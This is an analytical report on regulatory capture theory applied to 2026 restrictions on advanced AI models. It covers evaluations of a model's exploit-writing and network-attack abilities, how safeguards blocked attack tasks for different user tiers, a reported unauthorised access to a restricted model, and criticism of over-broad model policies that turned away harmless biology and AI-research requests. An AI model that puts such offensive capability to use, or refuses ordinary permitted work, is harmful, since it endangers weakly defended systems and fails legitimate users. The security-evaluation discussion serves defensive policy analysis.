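Kwak gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal agency that supervised national banks proposed a rule that classified late fees as interest. Under that rule, Citibank had to obey only the law of South Dakota, where it had put its card business because of the favourable rules. The Supreme Court deferred to the agency, and Citibank won. Although this looks like capture, Kwak points out that the agency had a respectable argument,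 since banks that don't have to follow fifty sets of fee rules may be able to lend more cheaply. The later financial crisis doesn't prove that officials acted badly either, because a reasonable gamble can fail.

Kwak has since admitted that cultural capture is difficult to demonstrate. Regulatory decisions have many causes, and in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) he remarks that it is hard to find data on such things as how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. Carpenter and Moss would require proof that firms set out to shape officials' outlook for their own gain, which is hard to provide when the alleged influence consists of dinners and friendships.

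Kwak's banking cases mostly involve officials loosening rules or declining to enforce them. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and think it accounts for most of the recent complaints about captured agencies. They also expect a shared outlook to lead more readily to weaker rules than to barriers to entry. All the firms in an industry can unite behind lower costs, whereas a barrier helps some of them and hurts others. An industry that has captured its regulator may therefore end up with very little regulation.

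### How a costly rule can be profitable

A firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out the conditions under which this happens. Their paper is mainly about antitrust law, but it includes product standards and government regulations among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm takes the market price as given and produces until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals that price. The dominant firm sells to whatever demand the fringe leaves over. Now suppose a rule raises everyone's costs. The small firms produce less, which leaves more demand for the dominant firm and lets it charge more for the same quantity. Call that increase in price Δ*P* and the increase in the dominant firm's own average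 cost Δ*AC*. If the firm goes on selling its original quantity *x*, its profit changes by

(Δ*P* − Δ*AC*) × *x*.

So the firm gains whenever Δ*P* is greater than Δ*AC*. It can generally do better still by adjusting how much it sells.

The size of Δ*P* depends on the market. For a small increase in the rivals' marginal cost, Δ*MC*, the model gives

Δ*P* = Δ*MC* × *sη* / (*sη* + *ε*),

where *s* is the rivals' combined share of the market, *η* measures how strongly their output responds to price, and *ε* how strongly customers' demand does. Suppose the rivals have 40% of the market, *η* is 2 and *ε* is 0.5. A rule that adds $10 to the rivals' marginal cost then raises the price by about $6.15, and the dominant firm profits if its own average cost rises by less than that. If customers can easily go without the product, so that *ε* is 4, the price rises by only $1.67. If *ε* stays at 0.5 but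 the rivals have just 10% of the market, the increase is $2.86. A firm that already has nearly the whole market thus gains less on each unit from burdening its competitors, because they were doing less to hold down the price.

#### Fixed costs

Much of the cost of compliance is roughly fixed, because a firm must hire lawyers, write reports and pay for audits whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If a rule cost every firm $20 million a year, that would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million.

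A fixed cost does not change the cost of producing one more unit, so a small rival that stays in business has no reason to produce less, and the price stays the same. The large company gains only if the rule drives rivals out or deters new ones. In this example, it would break even if their absence let it charge 0.04% more without losing sales. One small firm's departure might not raise the price even that much, since its entire revenue is only 0.1% of the large company's. The large company would gain more if the rule stopped a firm that might have grown into a serious competitor, but researchers cannot count the firms that never started.

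A revenue threshold changes who pays. Here is the same $20 million rule with and without an exemption for firms that take in less than $500 million:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue if everyone must comply | Cost as a share of revenue with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0 |
| $499 million | 4% | 0 |
| $500 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and the largest still pays, so the rule favours the small firm. The exemption saves the small firm from a ruinous bill but gives it hardly any advantage over a large competitor that pays 0.04% of its revenue. A firm just below the threshold, with revenue of $499 million, would owe $20 million a year if it earned another $1 million, so it might stop growing or sell itself to a larger company that already complies. Phasing the cost in as revenue rises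 would reduce that problem.

Real governments have sometimes favoured small firms much more strongly. Under the oil import quotas that Stigler criticised, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, and the largest received 3.8%. He thought small firms had more influence in politics than their size would give them in a market. So a regulation that an industry has won for itself need not favour its largest firms.

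### A measured case: European data protection

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. The law restricts the use of personal data and allows fines of up to 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue for violations. Websites routinely pass data about their visitors to outside vendors that sell advertising space or count visits.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied what happened to those vendors. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares and ranges from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. They defined a vendor's market share as its share of all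 the links between websites and vendors.

One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, so the index for the whole market rose 17%, from 146 to 171. Among advertising vendors it rose 25%, from 348 to 436. When sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of the two, they kept Google in 98.9% of cases.

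The law probably caused the initial change, since about three quarters of the fall in vendor use came within days of the deadline. The long-run effect is less certain. By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to its starting level, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues had no comparable group of websites unaffected by the law, and vendor use had already been growing. They also had no price data, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their position to charge more. Even at its peak, the overall index was far below the 2,500 at which American regulators then called a market highly concentrated.

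The fixed costs of compliance may not explain the result, because website owners chose the vendors. An owner who fears a fine may prefer a vendor with a better product or one that seems more likely to comply, and either preference would help a large company. The study shows that a rule can favour incumbents, at least for a while, but it does not show capture, because it contains no evidence that Google or Facebook sought the law to gain this advantage.

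### What it takes to prove capture

American airline regulation comes closer. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the airline business from 1938, and by 1971, when Stigler was writing, it had not allowed any new trunk lines (major long-distance carriers). In Senate hearings in 1975, a Justice Department official accused regulatory agencies in general of using their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate.

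The Board's record meets much of the standard of proof that Carpenter and Moss propose. One could define the public interest as the cheapest flights compatible with safety, though a defender of the Board could argue that competition would leave small towns without service. More than thirty years without a new major carrier is good evidence that policy favoured the airlines over passengers. It is harder to show that the airlines brought this about. Carpenter and Moss regard the Board as probably the best American candidate for a full demonstration of capture, but they find the proof of the industry's role "elusive".

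Regulatory capture is hard to identify partly because people easily mistake evidence of what an industry wanted for evidence of what it did. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which had been supervising railways for only a few years. Olney expected the Commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision and gradually adopt the railways' point of view. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that one interested observer predicted capture.

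Airline regulation also shows that a protected industry can lose its protection, since Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Yandle attributes the change to rising energy prices, population shifts, new aircraft and research that publicised the costs of the old system. In 1983 some airline executives still wanted regulated prices to return, which suggests that the rules had benefited them but doesn't show who had obtained the rules.

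### Explanations that resemble capture

If capture explains a rule, the industry should have asked for the rule, or for the features that favour the industry, before officials adopted them. The industry should also defend the rule when others propose repeal, and officials should pass over alternatives that would serve the public purpose just as well but protect the industry less. Stigler applied this last test to the oil quotas, which the government justified on grounds of national defence. He argued that a tariff would have kept out foreign oil more cheaply, because the treasury would have collected the profits that the quotas gave to refiners.

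A refusal to sell may exclude a competitor without help from the state. Salop and Scheffman discuss the antitrust case of Klor's, a retailer whose larger competitor, Broadway-Hale, was accused of persuading suppliers not to deal with it. Losing the most efficient suppliers would have raised Klor's costs, just as a hostile regulation might. When a company refuses customers entirely by its own choice, one would expect the refusal to appear in its contracts or terms of service and to end when the company changes its mind. Its competitors remain free to serve the customers it turned away, whereas a rule produced by regulatory capture binds them too.

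Competitors could instead agree among themselves whom to refuse, which would make them a cartel. A cartel should leave traces of communication between the firms, and its members should adopt similar terms at about the same time. It should also be fragile, because any member can make money by quietly serving the excluded customers. This gives the cartel one reason to want regulation, since a government can punish firms that serve those customers. Similar terms do not prove an agreement, though, because firms that face the same danger may independently respond similarly.

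Political favouritism and punishment begin with officials rather than the industry. An administration might reward a company that supports it or hurt one that has annoyed it. Each company's treatment should then depend on its relations with the people in power, so two firms with similar products and market positions may fare differently. It should also change when the two sides reconcile or a new government takes office. Established firms can easily be the victims. Favouritism starts to become capture if the favoured firm lobbied for its treatment and the government keeps giving it.

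Officials may also make mistakes, especially if they act quickly on poor information. Honest errors should hurt established firms about as often as they help them, and officials should correct these errors once they learn more, although embarrassment may slow them down. A single mistaken order is therefore weak evidence of capture, whoever gained from it, but a long run of mistakes favouring the same firms is much harder to explain as honest error.

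## The national security case for restricting access

The security argument for restricting a model depends mainly on how long it takes to repair software. A frontier model can find software flaws and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) more cheaply and in greater numbers than people can. This helps both attackers and defenders, but attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Defenders have to confirm it, write a fix and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it, which can take months. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers will benefit first. To prevent this, the developer should give the model to defenders before anyone else.

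Anthropic's own researchers made this case when they announced Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compare such models with fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of random inputs to make it crash. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect AI models to favour defenders eventually too, but think attackers could have the advantage in the meantime if developers release them carelessly.

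This is an argument for a temporary restriction. Defenders of restrictions also worry about biological weapons, rival states copying a model's abilities, and model weights that nobody can take back once released. These worries could justify longer restrictions, but they rest on different evidence.

### What Mythos could do

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already good at finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated as high severity. The model was much worse at exploiting flaws, and succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to turn those in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced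 181 working exploits. This is a large change between one model and the next, but the exploits would not give an attacker access to an up-to-date computer, because the test covered only one component of the browser and Mozilla had already repaired the flaws.

A broader test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash that each model could cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step was complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets.

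The model was also cheap and easy to use. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen flaws, including one that was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits in the evening and had complete, working ones by morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that this ability to build whole attacks worried Anthropic most, more than the ability to find flaws.

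Those results come from the company that sells the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no earlier model had finished, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

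The simulated networks had no staff watching for intruders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, and could not say how well it would perform against good defences. That is still worrying, because many organisations are small and weakly defended.

The American evidence is less direct. CAISI's tests of Fable 5's safeguards are evidence about whether Anthropic could safely sell the model to the public, but not about how dangerous the model would be without those safeguards.

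### What defenders did with the time

A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. By late May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical severity. By October, Anthropic claimed at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thought the true impact was at least five times higher because only some partners had answered its survey.

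These are mostly counts of flaws found. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an analysis from a German AI site, points out that outsiders cannot see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own software. They can see Anthropic's separate effort to scan open-source projects, because Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count. On 2 November it stood as follows:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
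|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review, so some of them are probably false alarms. Even so, 629 fixes is a small number after seven months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217, including 15 since early September. According to KIberblick, the totals differ because VulnCheck used the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix. The higher number is the better measure of repair. VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, which may explain its tone, but its main complaint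 holds even with the higher number.

The delay comes mostly from people. Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Severity ratings are also disputed. At launch, contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. But in a later analysis that KIberblick cites via VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5% of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

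Companies fixing their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which is generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says these companies were faster because they didn't have to go through volunteers. So a defender with an ordinary model and the staff to use it may achieve more than one with Mythos but nobody to write patches.

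Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy" about the data. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws. As a partial remedy, it publishes a hash of each finding that it has reported or plans to report, which is a short code computed from the finding's details. Once the details are released, outsiders can check that they match the hash, which they would not if Anthropic had changed them. Until then, outsiders cannot use the hash to judge how serious the flaw is.

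### How much a head start is worth

Suppose that a new model can break into a certain number of systems, that defenders repair a fraction *r* of the remaining vulnerable ones each week, and that attackers get an equivalent model after *T* weeks. The share of systems that are safe by then is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

If *r* is 5%, then 49% of the systems are safe after 13 weeks and 74% after 26. Other repair rates give very different results:

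| Repaired each week | Safe after 13 weeks | Safe after 26 weeks | Safe after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 23% | 41% |
| 5% | 49% | 74% | 93% |
| 10% | 75% | 94% | over 99% |

At 5%, the first 13 weeks protect 49% of the systems, and the next 13 protect only another 25%. Users without access to the model still lose about as much each week. A restriction that was worthwhile in April may therefore not be worthwhile in October, even if nothing else has changed.

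Defenders who get access late lose much of the benefit. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, that about 150 more organisations would get access. If attackers had caught up after 13 weeks, these organisations would have had at most five weeks, enough to repair 23% of their vulnerable systems at the same rate.

A repair rate of 5% a week may be too high. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports the rating agency's finding that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, or about 5.4% a week. But organisations have most reason to fix these flaws quickly, and other evidence suggests a slower pace. If firms repaired 5% of their open flaws each week and new ones kept arriving steadily, about 52% of the open flaws at any time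 would be more than 90 days old. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the share was between 86% and 97% in data from 1,293 firms. Some systems seem to go unrepaired for a very long time, which a constant repair rate doesn't account for.

Open-source maintainers have been slower still. By 22 May they had patched 97 of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). They had patched 532 more by 2 November, while the backlog grew from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. That is about 23 patches a week, or less than 1% of the backlog. The true rate is probably higher because the backlog includes false alarms, but users may not have installed the patches that were released.

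All of this assumes that every flaw is equally dangerous, which could understate the value of a head start. In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of published flaws. If defenders can identify the flaws attackers would want and repair those first, fixing 12% might remove most of the danger.

VulnCheck is more sceptical about similar facts. Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that it credits to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the company exaggerated the danger. That doesn't follow, because defenders found and reported these flaws first, so the number could be low either because the flaws never mattered or because defenders reached them in time. It also doesn't show what attackers would have found if they had used Mythos themselves.

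The length of the head start, *T*, is mostly outside Anthropic's control. It ends when attackers get a comparable model without effective safeguards, from any source. The public release of Fable 5 in June therefore did not end it if the model's cybersecurity safeguards held. In April, the law firm CMS noted fears in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that open-weight models could reach similar capabilities within six months. Other developers may also reach them without aiming to. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to attack software, and Carlini and colleagues attribute its abilities to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which every leading developer is pursuing.

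### Biology, copying and released weights

The case for a head start is much weaker in biology. Human bodies can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine or a better system for detecting outbreaks may take years, so a few months' delay would achieve little. If a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, the developer should withhold that help from unvetted people indefinitely, while allowing as much ordinary biology as possible.

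The public evidence for this danger is also thinner. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview covers only cyberattacks, and skill at exploiting a browser is not evidence of what the model can do with pathogens. Anthropic tested the model for biological risks, but making a weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as the knowledge to answer test questions. The most useful experiment would compare how well people with the model and people with only ordinary reference sources perform laboratory tasks that are relevant to weapons but safe to study. If the model made a large difference, strict limits on its help with those tasks would be justified. That result would not necessarily justify Fable 5's original policy of sending most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, which inconvenienced many people with harmless questions.

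Rival states might also copy a model's abilities instead of developing their own. They could steal the weights or use distillation, which requires only a large number of the model's answers. Since the copy might have no safeguards, copying could end the defenders' head start early. This is a security reason to limit distillation, although such limits also protect the developer's sales. The reason is weaker for a model like Fable 5, because its classifiers block most requests for help with attacks. A copier would therefore collect few examples of the most dangerous ability unless the safeguards failed.

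Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so there is an advantage in waiting when nobody is sure how dangerous the model is. As Just Security puts it, a model whose weights are public "exists permanently, beyond anyone’s power to withdraw". A developer that withholds the weights can still release them later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model will cause $1 billion of damage a month, and that everyone will know after one month whether it does. If the model is closed, its owner can then switch it off, and the expected damage is $100 million. If the weights are public and defenders need a year to catch up, the expected damage is $1.2 billion.

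The danger from published weights may fade even though the weights are permanent, though perhaps not in biology. In cybersecurity it should fade, at least for organisations that install updates, because an attacker who still has a 2026 model in 2029 will be using it against software that defenders have checked with better models. Permanence is also a much weaker reason to restrict a model once someone else has published an equally capable one, because one more release adds little risk.

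Irreversibility is also a weak argument for limiting who can use a closed model. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the day it received the June order. Users kept what they had already obtained, but the company could stop them from getting more.

### Weaker models, excluded defenders and leaks

Critics object that restrictions are pointless because equivalent models already exist. That is a good objection to the June order if Anthropic's retests correctly showed that weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, but it was a poor one to Glasswing in April, when Mythos Preview far outperformed every other model that AISI had tested. Anthropic accepts that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims that Mythos Preview is better at finding the most sophisticated ones and at exploiting them. Restricting flaw-finding would therefore have protected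 very little, while restricting exploit development could still give defenders time. The objection will apply to exploits too as other models catch up.

Restrictions also exclude defenders. If only 40% of vulnerable systems belong to organisations with access, a weekly repair rate of 5% makes 19% of all systems safe after 13 weeks. Supporters of restrictions usually point out that Glasswing's partners maintain software that everyone else uses, so a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects millions of people who never had the model. But those repairs don't help a hospital with flaws in a program that its own staff wrote.

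A developer can reduce this problem by varying its safeguards by user. Anthropic tested its October access programme with 50 simulated cyberattack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users and 46 for users approved only for defensive work. For users approved to test security by attacking systems with permission, the safeguards blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same as with no safeguards, according to The Hacker News. So a company can serve many more defenders without giving all of them help with attacks. The test doesn't show how well Anthropic's vetting detects applicants who lie.

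Closed services also leak. Just Security noted that a group of unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview within weeks of the April launch. Such a leak is less serious than publishing the weights, because the company can close the accounts when it notices. An imperfect restriction can still be useful, since keeping out most criminals gives defenders time. But the people most likely to get around it are skilled and patient, and foreign intelligence services have many of them. Company restrictions are therefore probably better at stopping ordinary criminals than rival states, although political arguments for restriction often emphasise the states.

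### Whether resilience is the better investment

The most thorough criticism comes from *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. It argues that restrictions help only in the very short term, because an open model with the same risky capabilities is likely to appear within a year. In the meantime, it argues, restrictions concentrate control of AI in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from resilience. Resilience here means faster patching, stronger systems and ways of detecting an intruder even when nobody knows which flaw the intruder used. The article concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind.

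If defenders have a 13-week head start and repair 5% of the remaining vulnerable systems each week, 49% of systems are safe when it ends. Doubling the head start raises that share to 74%, and doubling the repair rate raises it to 75%. But a higher repair rate also keeps helping after attackers have caught up, protects against flaws that people find without AI, and doesn't depend on every other developer in the world holding back. A government should therefore usually prefer doubling the number of people who write and install patches to restricting access for another three months.

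It rarely faces that choice, though. Glasswing cost the government little, and Anthropic paid for it partly with its own money. The Stimson Center's main evidence of neglect is the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million in 2027 from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps organisations defend their networks. The cut would be a bad idea with or without restrictions on AI, and the article does not show that the restrictions led to it. The danger is that officials will treat a restriction as a solution and put off the repairs. If they do, *r* will stay low and the restriction will achieve very little.

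### Staged access and bans by nationality

The head-start argument supports choosing users by the software they maintain and whether they can be trusted with the model. Nationality is a poor guide to both. Foreigners maintain software that Americans use, and if they cannot use the model to look for flaws in it, those flaws remain in American systems too. The June order covered AISI's British evaluators as well as hostile spies, but it would not have affected an American criminal if Anthropic had been able to check citizenship.

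Supporters of a ban by nationality would need separate evidence that citizenship indicates a risk of misuse that ordinary vetting misses, and that the people excluded could not get equivalent help elsewhere. They would also have to count the foreign defenders who lose access to the model. The government published no such analysis for the June order.

The case is stronger for refusing service to organisations that a hostile state controls. Such a state's intelligence services are capable attackers with a reason to copy the model, and the refusal would deny access to few defenders whom the United States wants to help. The intelligence services could still try front companies or borrowed American accounts, so the rule might only delay them. But because the rule would depend on who controls the customer, a Canadian bank or a French engineer at an American laboratory could still use the model.

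## Does regulatory capture explain the restrictions?

The government published no security analysis for the June order, so other explanations remain possible. Critics most often cite regulatory capture. They were accusing Anthropic of it long before the order, and have since made the same charge about Project Glasswing, Fable 5's safeguards and the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026. These cases differ greatly in who asked for what, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

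### The accusation and Anthropic's replies

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* quotes his claim that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He mainly blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

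After the June order, an essay in Mises Wire, a publication of the free-market Mises Institute, set out the argument at more length. It argues that Anthropic was inviting the government to tip the market in its favour by describing AI as inherently dangerous and itself as uniquely responsible. The essay treats Glasswing as a marketing coup and as part of a longer campaign by the leading laboratories, going back to OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It also concedes that Amodei truly believes AI may threaten humanity.

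Some of the accusers have mixed interests. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, warned in September 2026 of "an oligopoly that controls all of our policy", according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?*. He objected to people close to OpenAI and Anthropic funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. Lonsdale is an investor in Anthropic and says he is proud of it, so if his accusation is right, the policy he criticised would presumably make him money.

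Sam Altman of OpenAI compared Anthropic's marketing to telling people that you are about to drop a bomb on them and then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, quotes the remark in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, which soon offered a security model to vetted users on similar terms. His complaint is also about salesmanship. Exaggerating a danger to sell a product may be dishonest, but it isn't regulatory capture unless a regulator acts.

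Amodei answered Sacks the same month. He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Lawfare also notes that he often asks legislators to reduce the burden on smaller companies not working at the frontier.

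This is a good reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush small start-ups, but a weaker reply to the claim that it wants to hold off its next serious rival, because a company approaching the frontier will at some point outgrow the exemption.

### Who has tried to influence the rules

The oldest evidence is Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he suggested that the government license and test models above a certain level of capability. Mises Wire points out that Anthropic endorsed a similar idea in a submission to a federal agency. Licensing is the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to want. But Congress did not create a licence, and the June 2026 executive order states that it does not create one. Altman's testimony shows what OpenAI was willing to ask for, much as Olney's letter shows what one railway lawyer expected, but neither establishes what the government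 later did or why.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen of them brought up agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals at the expense of others. They worried more about missing rules than about rules that keep competitors out. These are opinions about how influence works, and the interviews took place well before the restrictions of 2026.

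The companies' positions on actual bills vary. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the most expensive models. Anthropic asked for amendments and then gave the bill lukewarm support. The governor vetoed it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei recalls his mixed feelings about SB 1047. He says that Anthropic helped to pass California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all of which require developers to disclose safety information. He also backs two bills in Congress that would tighten export controls on chips. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has fought such controls for years.

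Money flows in both directions too. Federal disclosures for 2025 put Meta's lobbying at about $26 million, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's at about $3 million each. Those totals cover every subject a company lobbies on, which in Meta's case is a long list. Campaign money is easier to interpret:

- Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Lonsdale.
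- Meta set up committees of its own that year to support state candidates friendly to the industry.
- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. One of that group's leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, is among the people whom Amodei thanks for comments on his June essay.

Lonsdale complains about one side's outside groups while he funds the other side's. He may still be right, but this shows that the AI industry has no single position for a regulator to adopt. Anyone alleging capture in AI has to say which firm captured the regulator and how it overcame better-funded opponents.

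### Project Glasswing

No regulator required Glasswing, so private market power is a more accurate charge than regulatory capture. Anthropic alone decided which companies would get a tool that their competitors could not buy, and it gained publicity and closer ties with some very large customers. It could have been less restrictive from the beginning by publishing its criteria and letting any security team apply, and it did something like this in October, six months later. Giving defenders a head start was reasonable in April, but limiting access to companies Anthropic had picked was harder to justify.

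Mises Wire makes the more ambitious claim that Glasswing was a way of attracting favourable regulation. The best candidate for such regulation is the June executive order, under which a covered model goes to "trusted partners" before the public. This resembles Glasswing, and Amodei welcomed the order as a step in the right direction. However, the procedure can also delay Anthropic's own models, and some people in the industry had lobbied to make the review shorter. To show capture, critics would need evidence that Anthropic shaped the order in its own favour, such as a draft from its lobbyists that reappears in the text, but the critics discussed here offer no such evidence.

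### Fable 5's limits on AI research

Anthropic's commercial interest is clearest in the limit on using Fable 5 for frontier AI development, because the people most likely to run into it are building competing products. Ng asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google refusing to let people research rival search engines. He thinks Anthropic used safety arguments to hinder potential competitors after benefiting enormously from research that others had published freely.

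The safety argument has some merit. Amodei's June essay lists automated research and development among four dangers that the government should test for, because a model that speeds up AI research could bring the other three (cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control) sooner. But this is a reason to worry about whoever is doing the fastest automated research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has started to help build its own successors at several companies, including Anthropic. A limit on Anthropic's customers but not its own staff does little to reduce that danger, at least while Anthropic is in the lead.

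Anthropic could have chosen a narrower restriction. It already had a separate safeguard against distillation, and it could have vetted AI researchers as it vets security teams, so that a university group studying training methods got full answers. Regulatory capture doesn't explain the restriction, because again no regulator was involved. This report finds that Anthropic restricted competitors for its own benefit as well as for safety, and that the safety argument only weakly supports the restriction it chose.

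This could turn into capture if the government adopted Anthropic's view of the risk. Under the June proposal, officials could block a model because it was too good at AI research. The same test would apply to Anthropic's models, which is reassuring if it covers models used only internally. If it covers only models offered to the public, an established laboratory could still use a blocked model for its own research, while a newcomer whose model was blocked would lose the sales it needs to pay for the next one.

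### The June order and the Pentagon dispute

The order of 12 June fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic had captured its regulator. Anthropic did not ask for the order, objected to it, and lost its two best products for two to three weeks, while its competitors could keep selling theirs. OpenAI's advantage was brief, though, because the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6 before the end of June.

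Amazon may instead have captured the regulator, since its report prompted the order. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and its cloud business competes with Anthropic for some customers and sells Claude to others. spokes-wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)* lists these conflicting incentives and cautions that the published account of how the report reached senior officials is unverified. Amazon would have gained if customers had moved to its own models, but it would have lost on its Anthropic shares and its sales of Claude. Because these incentives conflict, a claim of capture would need direct evidence that Amazon asked for a ban, and reporting a flaw to the government is not the same as asking for a ban.

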